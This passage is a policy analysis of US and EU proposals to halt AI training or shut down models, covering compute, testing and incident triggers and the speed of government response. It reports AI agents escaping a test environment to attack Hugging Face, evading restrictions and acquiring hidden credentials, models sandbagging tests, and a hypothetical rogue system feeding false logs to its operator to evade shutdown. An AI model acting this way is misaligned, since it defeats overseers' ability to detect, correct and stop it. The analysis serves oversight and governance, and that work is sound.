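None of the actions in the bill stops training. The closest is slowing a model by cutting its compute, which the department could include in its rules. A company would argue that this applies to the model it already sells, not to a successor that has no users or revenue.

The bill could still interrupt automated AI research, because AI systems do that work through inference. If a covered model had sabotaged an attempt to shut it down, the secretary could order the company to stop running it, which would also stop the model's work on the next model. But the company could continue that work with another model or human researchers.

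The emergency power also begins only after an incident has happened, so it is a poor way to prevent one. A company would have 15 days to report an incident after learning of it. In the summer of 2026, OpenAI took nearly two weeks to notice what its agents were doing. With a similar delay and the full 15 days, the department would learn of an incident about four weeks after it happened.

The bill also excludes anything that happens in "red-teaming or other structured testing". Red-teaming means deliberately attacking or provoking a system to find its faults. But OpenAI's models were being tested when they broke out and attacked Hugging Face. TechRadar's *Why kill switches won't contain AI incidents* explains that Anthropic's models also reached real organisations' computers during tests, because someone had left supposedly isolated environments connected to the internet.

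OpenAI's lawyers could argue that everything its agents did was part of the test. The government could answer that the bill defines red-teaming as taking place in a controlled environment, and that an environment is not controlled once the agents have left it. But the bill does not define "other structured testing", so OpenAI would have a reasonable case.

The text of Lieu and Moran's bill on Lieu's website carries a drafting date of 13 July, eight days before OpenAI disclosed the break-in. They introduced the bill two days after the disclosure, according to IT Brew's *Why an AI 'kill switch' is complicated*, so people often treat it as a response to the break-in. The earlier drafting date may explain why the bill fits the incident so badly. Congress could improve the fit by ending the exclusion as soon as a system affects anything outside its test environment.

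### Other American proposals

Two other bills are similar to H.R. 9917: S. 5417 in the Senate, and one from Representative Thomas Kean, a New Jersey Republican. *AI Kill Switches* (Feldgoise, Chavez and Ji, 2026) groups all three with California's plans as proposals for switches that could interrupt an AI system during a harmful incident. In June, Moran also introduced the AI Incident Reporting Act, which would require developers to report safety incidents, according to Nextgov's *Lawmakers introduce bill mandating kill switches for AI models* (2026). The article also reports that other lawmakers, including the sponsor of the FRONTIER AI Act, saw the OpenAI break-in as a reason for more regulation.

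S. 2938, the Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act of 2025, comes closer to limiting development. It would set up a federal evaluation programme in the Department of Energy for systems trained with more than 10^26 operations. The programme would end after seven years unless Congress renewed it. LegisLetter's *S. 2938* explains that nobody could deploy a covered system without complying. A company that could not sell a model would have less reason to train it, but might still do so for its own research.

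Only the Sanders and Casar bill would stop training directly, and only until its new department was ready.

California could reach more developers than any other state, since 32 of the world's top 50 private AI companies are there, according to the State of California's *Executive Order N-9-26* (2026). Governor Gavin Newsom signed the order on 18 September 2026. It told state agencies to recommend by 16 November whether the law should require a kill switch, but does not itself require one, according to Asianet Newsable's *California Governor Gavin Newsom Moves To Push Independent Oversight*. Experts were also to consider having independent verifiers work inside frontier laboratories and test the switch regularly. Another proposal would change the state's definition of a critical safety incident to include the Hugging Face attack, according to Random Lengths News' *Newsom Orders AI Oversight,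 Advances AI "Kill Switch"* (2026). That would avoid the testing loophole in H.R. 9917. Newsom leaves office in January 2027, so his successor would have to sign any new law.

The White House has relied on voluntary arrangements. A June 2026 executive order asked companies to give the government access to their most advanced models up to 30 days before release. In September President Trump and six technology companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, which covers internal controls, an outside auditor and a board committee. The Associated Press reported that it was an agreement to "self-police", and nobody can enforce it in court.

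### What the European Commission can do

The EU already has a power that most of the American bills would create. Under Article 93 of the EU AI Act, the European Commission can ask a provider to reduce a serious risk, to restrict sales of a model, or to withdraw or recall it. Article 55, which sets duties for providers of the most capable general-purpose models, contains no shutdown power, as TechRadar points out. A provider that refuses a request under Article 93 can be fined up to 3% of its worldwide annual revenue or €15 million, whichever is higher. The Commission has been able to enforce these rules since August 2026. For a company earning $40 billion a year, 3% is $1.2 billion, which equals 60 days of the highest fine under H.R. 9917.

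The EU's AI Act requires a developer to notify the European Commission within two weeks of learning that a model will pass 10^25 operations in training, so the Commission may learn about a model before training ends. But the Act does not apply to research, testing or development before a model goes on the market or into service. The Commission could therefore keep a dangerous model off the EU market but could not stop a developer from training it, even in the EU.

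### Where the proposals stood in December 2026

| Measure | Who decides | What they could stop | Position in December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| US export rules | Commerce Department | Foreign access to controlled technology | In force |
| H.R. 9917 | Homeland Security | A running model, after an incident | In the House, no recorded vote |
| S. 2938 | Department of Energy | Deployment of models above 10^26 operations | Introduced in 2025, still a bill |
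| California's order | State agencies advise, legislature decides | Nothing yet | Recommendations were due on 16 November |
| EU AI Act | European Commission | Sale of a model in the EU | In force |
| White House accord | The companies | Nothing that a court could enforce | Signed in September |

PolicyRisk's *HR9917*, a page that tracks the bill, lists 11 cosponsors by 5 October, two of them Republicans, and no roll-call vote. In mid-November Feldgoise and colleagues still described the kill-switch bills as proposals. Any bill that this Congress has not passed when it ends on 3 January 2027 lapses and would have to be reintroduced. The defence bill was the most likely way to pass AI legislation in December, but the three AI bills that congressional leaders had agreed to include in it were about exports.

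### Choosing who decides

For a running model, H.R. 9917 answers the questions Klaassen and Frazier raised about kill switches. Nobody has answered them as fully for training, and who should decide depends on how long the halt would last.

A minister can act quickly and answers to an elected leader, but may favour some companies over others. The June order shows why this is a concern. David Sacks, Trump's former AI adviser, said a trusted partner of both Anthropic and the government had found a way round Fable 5's safeguards that could help make a working cyberweapon, and that Anthropic had refused to fix the problem or withdraw the model. Anthropic said the weaknesses were minor and that other public models had them too. The government was already in a dispute with Anthropic, had tried to label it a "supply chain risk", and reportedly had no plans to restrict other models with similar abilities.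 Even if officials were right about the danger, outsiders could not easily tell whether they were treating Anthropic fairly.

An expert agency could better judge technical evidence, but CAISI is small, and a president can pressure an agency's leaders. Days before the letter arrived, Amodei had argued that the government should be able to block models that outside assessors found too dangerous, with safeguards against political favouritism. He wanted mandatory tests for cyberattacks, biological weapons, loss of control and automated research that could speed up the other three, according to Just Security's *The Mythos Recall and Washington's Missing AI Safety Playbook*. The test for automated research matters most for a halt because it covers how a company develops AI as well as what it sells, but Amodei asked for a power to block deployment, not training.

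Courts are more independent, but they move slowly and depend on the evidence the two sides bring. Judges would be better at reviewing a halt than at ordering one in a hurry.

An international body could order a halt in several countries at once. The UN Security Council can bind every member state, but the United States and China can each veto its decisions. The vetoes may matter less than they seem to, since a worldwide halt would fail if either country refused to take part. The greater difficulty is that neither would want outsiders deciding when its companies must stop.

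These options can be combined. A law could let a minister or agency pause a training run for 30 days, and require a court to approve any extension on the advice of independent experts. A pause longer than six months might need a vote in Congress. The first order could come quickly because a short pause does little permanent damage. The company can resume roughly where it stopped, from the last saved copy of the model. At $2 per chip per hour, leaving 100,000 chips idle for 30 days would cost $144 million, much less than a company would lose if officials wrongly took its main product offline.

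A mistaken halt would do more harm the longer it lasted, so the government should have to produce stronger evidence as a halt continues. H.R. 9917 has rules on proportionality and review that Congress could copy. The bill sets no time limit on orders, which matters more for training because a halt could last for years.

### What a power over training would need

A law that allowed a halt to development would have to define a training run, probably by its compute, and let officials act before an incident. It would also have to cover post-training and automated research, or companies could keep improving their models after the large runs had stopped.

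A legal power to order a halt would need to bind the owners of the chips as well as the developers. Feldgoise and colleagues point out that the organisation able to carry out a shutdown may not be the one that developed the model. Anthropic and OpenAI mostly rent their chips, so a cloud company could end a training run by cutting off access, even if the developer refused to stop. H.R. 9917 gives officials no clear power to order a cloud company to do this.

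Congress can act quickly after a disaster, as it did when it passed the Patriot Act less than seven weeks after the attacks of 11 September 2001. But the Institute for Progress worries that lawmakers in a hurry will choose a crude measure. A bill written in advance would reduce that risk with almost no downside, and lawmakers could debate its time limits and appeals calmly, even if they did not intend to pass it yet. Once passed, it would bind only companies within reach of American law, and officials would still need to find the chips.

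## What evidence should trigger a halt

Lawmakers who want officials to stop a training run before anyone gets hurt have to decide what evidence would justify a halt. Each of the five main candidates can trigger an unnecessary halt or fail to trigger a necessary one.

| Trigger | What it measures | How a false alarm happens | How a missed alarm happens |
|---|---|---|---|
| Compute threshold | The size of a training run | A large run produces a harmless model | Better methods produce a dangerous model in a small run |
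| Failed capability test | What a model does under test conditions | The model passes an exam but could not do the real thing | The model underperforms, or the test omits the dangerous ability |
| Automated AI research | How much research AI does, or how fast AI improves | Automation rises but progress does not speed up | Companies measure it late or define it narrowly |
| Serious incident | Harm or misbehaviour that someone noticed | An operator's mistake looks like a dangerous model | The first serious incident is the catastrophe |
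| Judgement by named officials | Whatever the officials know | They panic or settle a political score | They wait for certainty |

Training compute is the only evidence for a halt that is known before training begins. But companies now get better results by running a trained model for longer, and a limit on training compute doesn't cover that extra computation. Ord argues in *Inference Scaling and AI Governance* that this shift from pre-training to inference may have profound effects on AI governance. An incident is the most persuasive evidence, but it comes after the other kinds, which is the weakness of the emergency power in H.R. 9917.

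### Why most alarms would be false

As a hypothetical example, suppose that 1 in 100 new models is dangerous and evaluators test 1,000 models. They use a good test, which flags 90% of the dangerous models and wrongly flags 5% of the harmless ones.

Suppose a test screens 1,000 models, ten of which are dangerous. It flags nine of the dangerous models and about 50 of the 990 harmless ones. About 50 of its 59 alarms, or 85%, are therefore false, even though the test classifies about 95% of the models correctly.

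Evaluators could require a model to fail a second, independent test before a halt begins. That would leave about eight true alarms and two or three false ones, but evaluators would miss two dangerous models instead of one. In practice the second test would help less, because tests of the same ability tend to have the same flaws.

The number of false alarms a government should accept depends on how it responds to each one. In the earlier example, leaving 100,000 chips idle for 30 days cost $144 million. Pausing for 30 days after each of the 59 alarms would cost about $8.5 billion, or a little under $1 billion for each dangerous model found. That could be reasonable if such a model might kill many people. A one-year halt costs twelve times as much, so it should require stronger evidence.

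### Coordinated pausing

The open letter of March 2023 would have stopped every large training run for six months, whatever the models could do. Six months later, Alaga and Schuett, in *Coordinated pausing*, proposed that developers stop only when a model fails a test. Their scheme has five steps:

1. Developers or outside auditors test frontier models for dangerous capabilities, such as finding software vulnerabilities or helping to develop biological weapons.
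2. If a model fails, its developer stops training it, pauses the development and deployment of similar models, and stops publishing related research.
3. Other developers learn of the failure and pause their own work on similar models.
4. The developer contains the model, works out why it failed and adds safeguards.
5. Developers resume only when they reach certain safety thresholds.

The scheme could rest on public pressure, a contract between companies, a single auditor who tests everyone's models, or a law. Alaga and Schuett thought the single auditor came closest to being both useful and achievable, but they eventually wanted a law. An auditor could also tell companies about a failure without competitors talking to each other, which might avoid breaking antitrust law.

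They did not settle the hardest definitions, namely which results count as a failure and which models count as similar. They wanted a high threshold because a pause is so intrusive, but not so high that dangerous models got through. They also saw that a leading developer could dishonestly trigger a pause to hold back its rivals, and that a lagging one might want a pause so that it could catch up. If most alarms prove false, people may also ignore a real one.

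Companies have adopted part of the scheme. *Harmonizing AI Safety Thresholds* (Anterola, Ball and colleagues, 2026) cites a 2025 count by the research organisation METR, which found conditions for halting development in 8 of 12 published safety policies. But each policy applies only to its own company, so one company's halt does not bind its competitors.

The companies' thresholds are also hard to compare. For cyberattacks, OpenAI's thresholds depend on what a model can do, while Google DeepMind's depends on how much extra harm to expect. The same model could therefore cross the lower of OpenAI's thresholds without crossing Google DeepMind's. Anthropic dropped its cyber category in February 2026. Companies often use private tests, so outsiders cannot easily check the results. Anterola and colleagues propose a common minimum threshold and a shared way to measure it. They worked out an illustrative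 version for cyberattacks, but found too little evidence to set a number for biological weapons.

Anthropic's own trials show how hard it can be to tell whether a model has reached a warning level. The trials measure how much a model improves people's scores on laboratory protocols, and Anthropic had set the warning level at 2x beforehand. Claude Opus 4 scored 1.82x and Opus 4.5 scored 1.97x. Opus 4.6 then seemed slightly less helpful than Opus 4.5. The trials were small and Anthropic reported no confidence intervals, so both the rise and the fall may be noise. A model may also perform below its ability if it recognises that it is being tested.

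### Setting a pace for American companies

The August 2026 post by Lifland and colleagues at the AI Futures Project relies on a milestone instead of a test. They are confident that aggressive pacing would be good from roughly the point they call Automated Coder, when companies would rather fire all their human software engineers than stop using AI. Their median estimates for reaching it range from 2027 to 2030. They disagree about whether to start aggressive pacing now, but they all want to try a moderate version at once, partly because people may not agree that AI has reached the milestone until it has passed more dangerous ones.

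The proposal has four options, to be adopted roughly in order. A temporary pause would come first, followed by either minimum compute shares or a limit on the models that companies may use for AI research. The cap on total risk would come last because it needs the most preparation. Each option after the pause requires officials to measure something different.

Under the compute shares, auditors would check that chips set aside for customers are serving customers. Companies would also have to agree not to train on customers' data or buy AI-generated data, since either would turn serving customers into research. Officials would adjust the shares using a general score of AI capability, based partly on private tests. A company might train its model to do badly on these tests, but Lifland and colleagues think auditors could probably detect this by training the model further on research tasks and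 seeing whether its score jumps.

The nine-month rule would require auditors to recognise when a model is helping with AI research. They would also need to know when its training finished, which one reader of the AI Futures Project's post thinks is quite difficult to define. The rule has a political advantage because it slows progress most if AI improves very fast, so people who doubt that this will happen should expect little slowdown.

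For the risk cap, outside assessors would estimate the chance that a company's work leads to an irreversible AI takeover. Lifland and colleagues give an illustrative limit of about 1% a month for each company. If three companies each ran that risk, the combined chance of a takeover would reach 40% after 17 months. They compare the 1% limit with the American aviation regulator's limit of one catastrophic failure per billion flight hours. An aircraft flying nonstop for a month at that limit would be about 14,000 times less likely to fail catastrophically than a company at the 1% limit would be to cause a takeover.

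All of these measures depend on access. Another reader pointed out that METR's work at Anthropic is the only example of auditors having employee-level access, and that Anthropic could withdraw it. A company could cooperate until an audit was about to slow its training, then restrict access. Bank examiners avoid this problem because the law gives them access.

### How well anyone can measure automated research

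The Institute for Progress's if-then plan also needs thresholds for automated AI research, but nobody has agreed on any. In autumn 2026, the three main ways to measure automated AI research all had serious gaps.

METR's time horizon is the length of task, in hours of skilled human work, that a model completes half the time. *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* (METR, 2026) called measurements above 16 hours unreliable with METR's existing tasks, and the leading models had already reached that limit. A trigger set at one month of work would therefore be beyond what the test can measure. *Measuring AI R&D Automation* (Chan, Padarath and colleagues, 2026) adds that benchmarks may not reflect how much research companies automate. It proposes also tracking how researchers spend their time, how much of the research budget goes to capital instead of staff, and how often AI systems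 subvert the work.

Companies can also rate how much of their own AI research is automated. Anthropic says Claude led 26% of its AI research and development in August 2026, meaning that Claude did most of a task from a high-level request while a person supervised and approved the result. Anthropic used its own models to make the ratings. *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (Bodkin, Sokhansanj and Hadfield, 2026) reports that OpenAI publishes similar figures, but that neither company has proposed a level at which it would slow down.

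The automated share of research is also a poor guide to how fast research is going. If the automated part took no time and the rest went at its old speed, research could go at most 1 / (1 − a) times as fast, where a is the automated share of the original working time. That limit is 1.35 times as fast at 26%, 10 times at 90% and 20 times at 95%. A small error in the measured share would hardly matter today but would matter a great deal near full automation, when officials would most need an accurate figure.

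The third approach is to measure the speed of progress. Anterola and colleagues would choose a measure of AI capability, fit a trend, and check whether a new model breaks it. But the answer depends on the measure. Anthropic's and Epoch AI's benchmark results differ on whether progress has sped up, so the same trigger could have been met under one set of tests but not the other.

Some researchers doubt that any fixed red line will work. Bodkin and colleagues cite a survey of 25 AI researchers in which 14 ranked automated AI research as a serious or primary risk. But one said that "the more concrete your red line, the more decoupled it becomes" from the danger.

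Bodkin and colleagues would instead test whether people still understand the work. Independent auditors would pick a piece of research, such as a change to a training method, and ask the team responsible to explain it without help from AI. If the team could not, it would stop work on that piece and on any release that depended on it. A unit that failed repeatedly would lose its permission to release anything. Nobody has tried this at a frontier company, and a team that understood its work could still build a dangerous model. But the test doesn't depend on a forecast of how fast AI will improve, and it checks whether anyone would notice if something went wrong.

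### Conditions for restarting

The rules for ending a halt matter as much as the trigger, because they largely determine what the halt costs and what companies do during it. A halt that ends when companies fix the problem gives them a reason to pay for the necessary research, whereas they can wait out a halt that ends on a fixed date. Officials may also hesitate to order a halt if they don't know how they would lift it.

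If developers can restart after passing a test, a dangerous model may eventually pass through repeated attempts. The test in the earlier example misses 1 dangerous model in 10, so if each result is independent, an unchanged dangerous model has a 52% chance of passing at least once in seven attempts. Alaga and Schuett suggest making it harder to restart than to avoid a pause, with more demanding and more varied tests. They leave open who should decide when to restart, and list the developers themselves, an auditor, an industry body and a regulator as possibilities. Without a binding rule, companies whose own models never failed will probably want to resume first.

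Other proposals differ mainly in whether the halt ends when regulators are ready or when AI is safe. Lifland and colleagues would end a pause once more flexible limits were in place, and would let American companies speed up again if China were about to overtake them. The Sanders and Casar bill would continue the halt until a department was fully staffed and had issued its rules. Barnett and Scher would continue it until there were robust solutions to the dangers, and the Future of Life Institute's statement would continue it until there was scientific consensus and public support. Under Bodkin and colleagues' plan, a team could resume as soon as auditors confirmed that it had fixed the failure.

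A government might meet the first kind of condition within a year or two. Nobody knows how long the second would take, so a halt that depends on it could last for decades.

### Automatic or discretionary triggers

An automatic trigger would start a halt whenever a measurement crossed a fixed limit, without anyone deciding to act. It would give companies less chance to argue for one more month before halting, and would apply to every company equally. Lifland and colleagues point out that bribery is easier to catch under a fixed limit, because a company either kept to it or did not. Rival countries might also find it easier to trust a number that both can check than each other's judgement.

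But an automatic trigger depends on accurate measurement. Stock exchanges can halt trading automatically because everyone sees the same price, and there is no equivalent measure of how dangerous an AI model is. Companies would also learn to stay just below the threshold. Alaga and Schuett expect developers to train their models to pass the tests, and suggest keeping some of the tests secret. An official with discretion could act on a danger that nobody had thought to measure, but could also ignore a clear warning.

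Automatic triggers and officials' judgment can work together if the automatic pause is short and inexpensive. A failed test or a large training run could automatically start a 30-day pause, and officials would then have to decide whether to extend it. At $144 million each, false alarms would be tolerable as long as they were not too frequent. Lawmakers would have to choose what happens if officials reach no decision by day 30, because a company could resume work by delaying the investigation if the pause lapses by default, and officials could prolong the pause by doing nothing if it continues by default.

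## Whether a halt could take effect before a fast takeoff

Even when a halt starts automatically, somebody has to notice that a company has crossed the limit, stop the chips, and check that they have stopped. AI may keep improving during these steps. In a fast takeoff, capability would rise over days, weeks or a few months, and ordinary institutions could not keep up. Whether a prepared halt would help then depends on how long the response takes and how much AI improves in that time.

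### How far AI gets while governments respond

A response has five stages:

1. Notice: somebody detects the event or measurement that should trigger a halt.
2. Agree: officials decide that the evidence is good enough and that a halt is the right answer to it.
3. Order: they write a lawful order and get it to whoever controls the chips.
4. Carry out: the company, its cloud provider or a team of inspectors stops the work.
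5. Confirm: officials check that the work has stopped everywhere the order applies.

The middle stages require gathering information as well as signing an order. According to Feldgoise and colleagues, anyone ordering an emergency shutdown has to know the source of the incident, the least disruptive way to stop it, who controls that mechanism and how to contact them. A government halting a training run would need the same information, though most of it is easier to get.

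If AI capability doubles every D days and the whole response takes R days, capability meanwhile grows by a factor of

2^(R/D).

Capability has no agreed unit, so the examples here use METR's time horizon as a proxy. It is an imperfect one, because a model that can do tasks twice as long is not necessarily twice as dangerous. Anthropic and Britain's AI Security Institute put the recent doubling time at about four months, or 122 days, while the Institute for Progress uses a slower figure of about seven months. For a fast takeoff, the examples assume a doubling time, D, of 7 days. That figure is invented, but it is similar to the Institute for Progress's most worrying scenarios, in which leaps as large as the one that came with Anthropic's Mythos model arrive every week or every day.

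Delays observed in two 2026 incidents can be used for R. OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face between 11 and 13 July. Hugging Face disclosed the break-in on 16 July, and on 20 July, seven to nine days after the attack, OpenAI concluded that its own agents were probably responsible. (Senator Sanders's office put the delay at nearly two weeks, possibly counting from when the agents first got round the company's restrictions.) In the other incident, Australia learned on 10 September of an intrusion that had happened 84 days earlier, on 18 June.

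| Delay | Growth if capability doubles every 122 days | Growth if it doubles every 7 days |
|---|---|---|
| 7 days | 1.04 times | 2 times |
| 9 days | 1.05 times | 2.4 times |
| 84 days | 1.6 times | 4,096 times |

If a model can do 16-hour tasks now, then at the present pace it would be able to do tasks of about 26 hours 84 days later. If the task length doubled every week instead, it would reach 65,536 hours, or about 33 years of full-time work. A developer would run short of chips or data long before then, so this is not a forecast, but a government that heard about a fast takeoff 84 days late would still have missed it.

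Both delays cover only the first stage, not deciding on a halt or carrying one out, and they measure different parts of that stage. OpenAI took seven to nine days to trace the attack to its own systems, while Australia's 84 days ended only when somebody told the government. The next table adds the other stages. Its figures are invented, except for the 9 days.

| Stage | Unprepared government | Prepared government |
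|---|---|---|
| Notice | 9 days | 2 days |
| Agree | 14 days | 1 day |
| Order | 5 days | 1 day |
| Carry out | 2 days | 1 day |
| Confirm | 10 days | 2 days |
| Total | 40 days | 7 days |
| Growth if capability doubles every 122 days | 1.3 times | 1.04 times |
| Growth if it doubles every 7 days | 52.5 times | 2 times |

At the present pace, responding faster hardly matters, because capability grows only about half a percent a day. If it doubled every week, it would grow about 10% a day, and the 33 days that preparation saves would be the difference between an AI that had become twice as capable and one that had become 50 times as capable.

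Carrying out the order is probably the quickest stage. In June, Anthropic withdrew two models within hours of a letter from the Commerce Department. Confirming that everyone has complied takes longer, and an unprepared government is most likely to forget this stage. Most capability growth should stop when the chips do, but until officials have checked, they can't rule out that somebody is still going.

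The estimate that the prepared government would notice a takeoff in two days also assumes constant monitoring. If evaluators test a company's models once a month, a takeoff could begin the day after a test, and with capability doubling every week, the models would be almost 20 times as capable by the next test.

### The ladder of emergency responses

The most detailed study of how a real shutdown would go is about stopping an AI system that has escaped control, not halting AI development. Colgan and colleagues, led by a political scientist at Brown University, asked whether American officials could stop such a system by cutting its electricity. They arrange the possible responses on a six-rung ladder and explain how each could fail.

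| Rung | Who acts | How it could fail |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Detect the problem | The developer or the firm using the model | The system hides its activity, or nobody is watching closely |
| 2. Disconnect it from the network and cancel its credentials | The developer or cloud provider | The system holds accounts or access keys that no human knows about |
| 3. Shut down the model | The developer | Copies are running on machines that the developer doesn't control |
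| 4. Shut down the facility | The data centre's operator | The operator refuses, is out of reach, or has lost control of its own systems |
| 5. Force the facility off the network | Internet carriers and exchanges | Officials must reach many private firms, and one missed connection is enough |
| 6. Cut the grid power | The utility, grid operator or government | Backup power takes over, or the system is running abroad |

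Some of these failures have started to appear. Colgan and colleagues see signs from testing that AI agents may be able to evade detection, and agents have acquired and used credentials that their operators did not know about.

Cutting the power is the last resort because it is the bluntest and most expensive response. It would matter only if every other response had failed, which could happen because the developer is unwilling to act, the developer is unable to act, the system has turned the company's own monitoring against it, or people cannot agree quickly enough that control has been lost. A capable system could cause any of these failures by deceiving or pressuring the people who would give the order. Colgan and colleagues therefore warn against treating all four happening at once as unlikely bad luck, since a hostile system would try to cause them.

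The example involves a moderately dangerous system, because in a civilisational emergency officials might ignore the legal obstacles. A mid-sized firm licenses a frontier model, adapts it for commercial cyber operations and runs it on rented machines. Over several weeks, the system breaks into a few hundred organisations, including hospitals and utilities, and extracts money disguised as consulting fees. Meanwhile, it feeds the firm false logs, so the firm's monitoring shows nothing wrong. The original developer can't help, because the licence gives it no control over the adapted system.

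Officials could not lawfully cut a data centre's power fast enough. Colgan and colleagues identify five ways in which an order to do so could fail, including difficulty finding the machines, backup power, and several legal and institutional uncertainties. Existing proposals, they say, concentrate on who should decide to stop a system and neglect how anyone would do it. They also assume that the system cannot quickly set itself up elsewhere. If it can do so before officials detect it and issue an order, cutting the power is unlikely to work.

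### Why cutting the power may not stop the chips

Data centres prepare for losing grid power, and those in Virginia have shown that they can run without it. In July 2024, a transmission line fault disturbed the voltage in northern Virginia, and about 1,500 megawatts of data centre demand dropped off the grid at 60 points served by 25 substations, according to a law firm's briefing, Willkie's *FERC orders new reliability standards for data centers and other computational loads* (2026). On 22 July 2026, more than 3,000 megawatts dropped off in the same way, again after a single fault, according to POWER Magazine's *T&D Power Direct* (2026). The data centres in the second event had switched to backup power, according to DNV's *FERC Order RD26-7-000*.

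Gottlieb, citing the state's environment department, reports in *Data Centers and Outages* that data centres ran on backup power for several days after a substation fire in Loudoun County, Virginia, in the summer of 2025. With weekly doubling, capability would grow noticeably in that time.

A growing number of sites don't depend on the grid. Axios' *Cracks appear in the vision of off-grid AI data centers* (2026) reports that the risk analysis firm Occam Edge tracks 12 projects that plan to use on-site power as their main supply, with a combined announced capacity of about 10.6 gigawatts. At roughly 100 megawatts per 100,000 chips, that could power about 100 clusters of the size in the earlier training example, though many of these projects may never open. In July, an official in New Mexico rejected a gas pipeline for one of the largest, a 2.5-gigawatt campus for Oracle and OpenAI. TechRadar's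 *US data center power demand outpaces supply by 10x* reports that Anthropic is investing $3.4 billion in on-site gas turbines to bring new sites into service.

Even if a data centre loses its main on-site power source, its computers may keep running. When the gas turbines at a small off-grid data centre in Virginia failed for 24 hours in July 2026, the site ran on diesel generators. To black out a site like that, officials would have to shut off the turbines, the diesel generators and any batteries. That would require people inside the building, who could just as well switch off the racks.

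### Grid rules that cut off large users

Grid operators are gaining authority over data centres for reasons unrelated to dangerous AI. Gibson Dunn's *DOE's Emergency Order Signals New Role for Data Centers' Backup Power* reports that on 18 May 2026 the energy secretary authorised PJM, which runs the grid in Virginia and much of the surrounding region, to order data centres to run their backup generators as a last resort before or during rolling blackouts. PJM has requested this authority several times but had not used it when Spotlight PA (2026) reported on the orders in July.

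An order of this kind would do little to bring about a halt. A data centre that runs on its own generators takes less from the grid but keeps computing. The law behind the orders lets the secretary require companies to generate, deliver or transmit electricity, so a government lawyer would struggle to argue that it also lets the secretary withhold electricity from computers.

Texas has gone further. In July 2026, state regulators allowed a data centre to connect next to a wind farm on condition that it could cut its power use rapidly in a grid emergency, and the decision could become a template for similar sites (Wilden 2026, *Texas approves AI data center co-location next to wind farm*). A 2025 state law also requires connection standards for new sites that use more than 75 megawatts, including disclosure of their backup generation (Blumrosen 2026, *Public Utility Commission Of Texas Issues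 Proposed Rules For Large Load Interconnections*). The 100,000-chip cluster described earlier would exceed 75 megawatts once its cooling and other equipment were running, so Texan officials would have a record of the site and of how long it might run without the grid.

People can support rules like these without agreeing that AI is dangerous. But the rules apply only when electricity is scarce, so they would not cover a dangerous training run at other times. Congress or a state could extend them to cover a halt order, and the equipment, contacts and drills would already be in place.

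A government ordering a halt would also have to protect the power grid. *Texas PUC approves ‘ride-through’ rules for data centers* (DiGangi, 2026) describes rules meant to keep large computing sites connected through brief disturbances, because losing so much demand at once can destabilize the grid. An order that stopped every frontier site in the same minute could cause the kind of sudden drop the Texas rules are meant to prevent. Officials would do better to have the sites reduce power in steps over a few hours, a delay that would matter very little even in a fast takeoff.

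### What changes at a training site

Colgan and colleagues studied the sites where deployed models run, which are smaller and harder to find than training sites. A halt on training therefore avoids several of the problems they found.

The first is location. In the plan from MIRI's team, authorities find clusters of 100,000 chips on the first day. *There may be powerful AI safety levers in the energy sector*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, points out that people can copy a model, but a site that needs hundreds of megawatts is hard to move or hide. It recommends energy controls as one layer among several, since they may fail for different reasons than chip or software controls. It concedes that developers could evade them by using off-grid power or spreading the work over many sites.

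A training site also has an owner who can receive an order. The system in the Brown scenario is dangerous because nobody controls it, but a company normally still controls its own training run. So a halt order would usually work at the third or fourth rung, where the company stops the run or the data centre switches off the machines. Cutting the electricity would be necessary only if both refused.

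Backup power is also less of an obstacle to halting training. A developer has less reason to buy generators for training than for serving customers, because an interrupted run can restart from its last saved copy. Some large sites do have their own power supply. xAI's Colossus facility in Memphis uses gas turbines, and it added batteries to smooth its power swings after some turbines cracked, according to Fortune's *AI's volatile power demand is damaging its own data centers* (2026). Officials could still interrupt a run there by disconnecting the cables between racks.

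These advantages shrink if automated AI research is driving the takeoff. That work is inference, so AI systems could continue it at any of the smaller sites, and officials would again have to find and stop running models. A company could fully obey an order to stop its largest training run while thousands of copies of its existing model kept looking for better methods. To work in a fast takeoff, the order would have to cover those copies from the start, and officials would need to know where they were running.

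### The evidence on takeoff speed

The likelihood of the 7-day case depends on what happens once AI does most AI research. The Institute for Progress reports that leaders at OpenAI and Anthropic expect full automation by 2028, and cites a simple forecast by METR that AI will be able to do more than 99% of AI research tasks by 2032.

Some experiments suggest that models are already good at parts of AI research. Anthropic found that its models now significantly outperform people at speeding up AI training, given the same amount of time. On an open problem in AI safety that required proposing and testing ideas, its models achieved a 97% improvement, compared with 23% for two human researchers who had a similar budget of five to seven days. This result is impressive, but it covers only one problem and two people, and Anthropic was testing its own models.

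None of this shows that progress is about to speed up. Epoch AI's benchmarks showed no acceleration as of August 2026, although AI was already doing a large share of the programming at AI companies. The Institute for Progress thinks full automation might only keep the current trend going. It also says growth could slow if companies run out of useful data, or if progress on problems with checkable answers, such as mathematics, doesn't carry over to messier work.

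According to the forum post *Who is responsible for shutting down rogue AI*, there is a compelling theory that if takeoff is fast, the first AI system that seriously threatened to take over would very likely be the last, and nobody would get a chance to respond. But the post also argues that AI agents still lag behind people at long-term planning, and that current methods need a lot of compute and data. If capabilities keep growing so unevenly, people may face a dangerous AI system that still has weaknesses they can exploit.

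A large training run takes months, so weekly doublings of capability would have to come from quicker changes, such as post-training, better tools for existing models, or new methods that save compute. Researchers disagree about how much these can improve capability without more chips.

A slow start would give governments some notice. Suppose the first doubling takes 122 days and each later one takes 20% less time than the last (an invented rate). The tenth doubling would take 16 days and the fourteenth less than 7. The first thirteen would take about 19 months. A government that began to prepare when the first doubling came in faster than expected would have well over a year to shorten its response. If it spent that year debating whether the trend was real, its response would still take 40 days when doublings took about a week.

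Nobody has observed a takeoff, and the evidence so far fits a gradual one better than a sudden one. This is only modestly reassuring, because the most important evidence would come from inside AI companies, where models can be months ahead of the public ones, so outside benchmarks would show the change late.

### Acting before the danger

A government that responds slowly could trigger the halt earlier. If it needs R days to act and AI capability doubles every D days, it has to start when AI reaches 1 / 2^(R/D) of the dangerous level. With weekly doubling, the prepared government in the table could wait until AI was halfway to the dangerous level, while the unprepared government would have to start at 2%.

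A government that halts early enough to be safe against weekly doubling will halt too early if progress stays on trend. At the present pace of one doubling every 122 days, AI would reach half of the dangerous level about four months before it became dangerous, and 2% of that level about 23 months before. A prepared government could wait until the halfway point and would halt about four months too early, while an unprepared one would have to halt at 2%, nearly two years too early. This difference gives even someone who thinks a fast takeoff is unlikely a reason to prepare, because a government that can respond faster does not have to halt as early to be safe.

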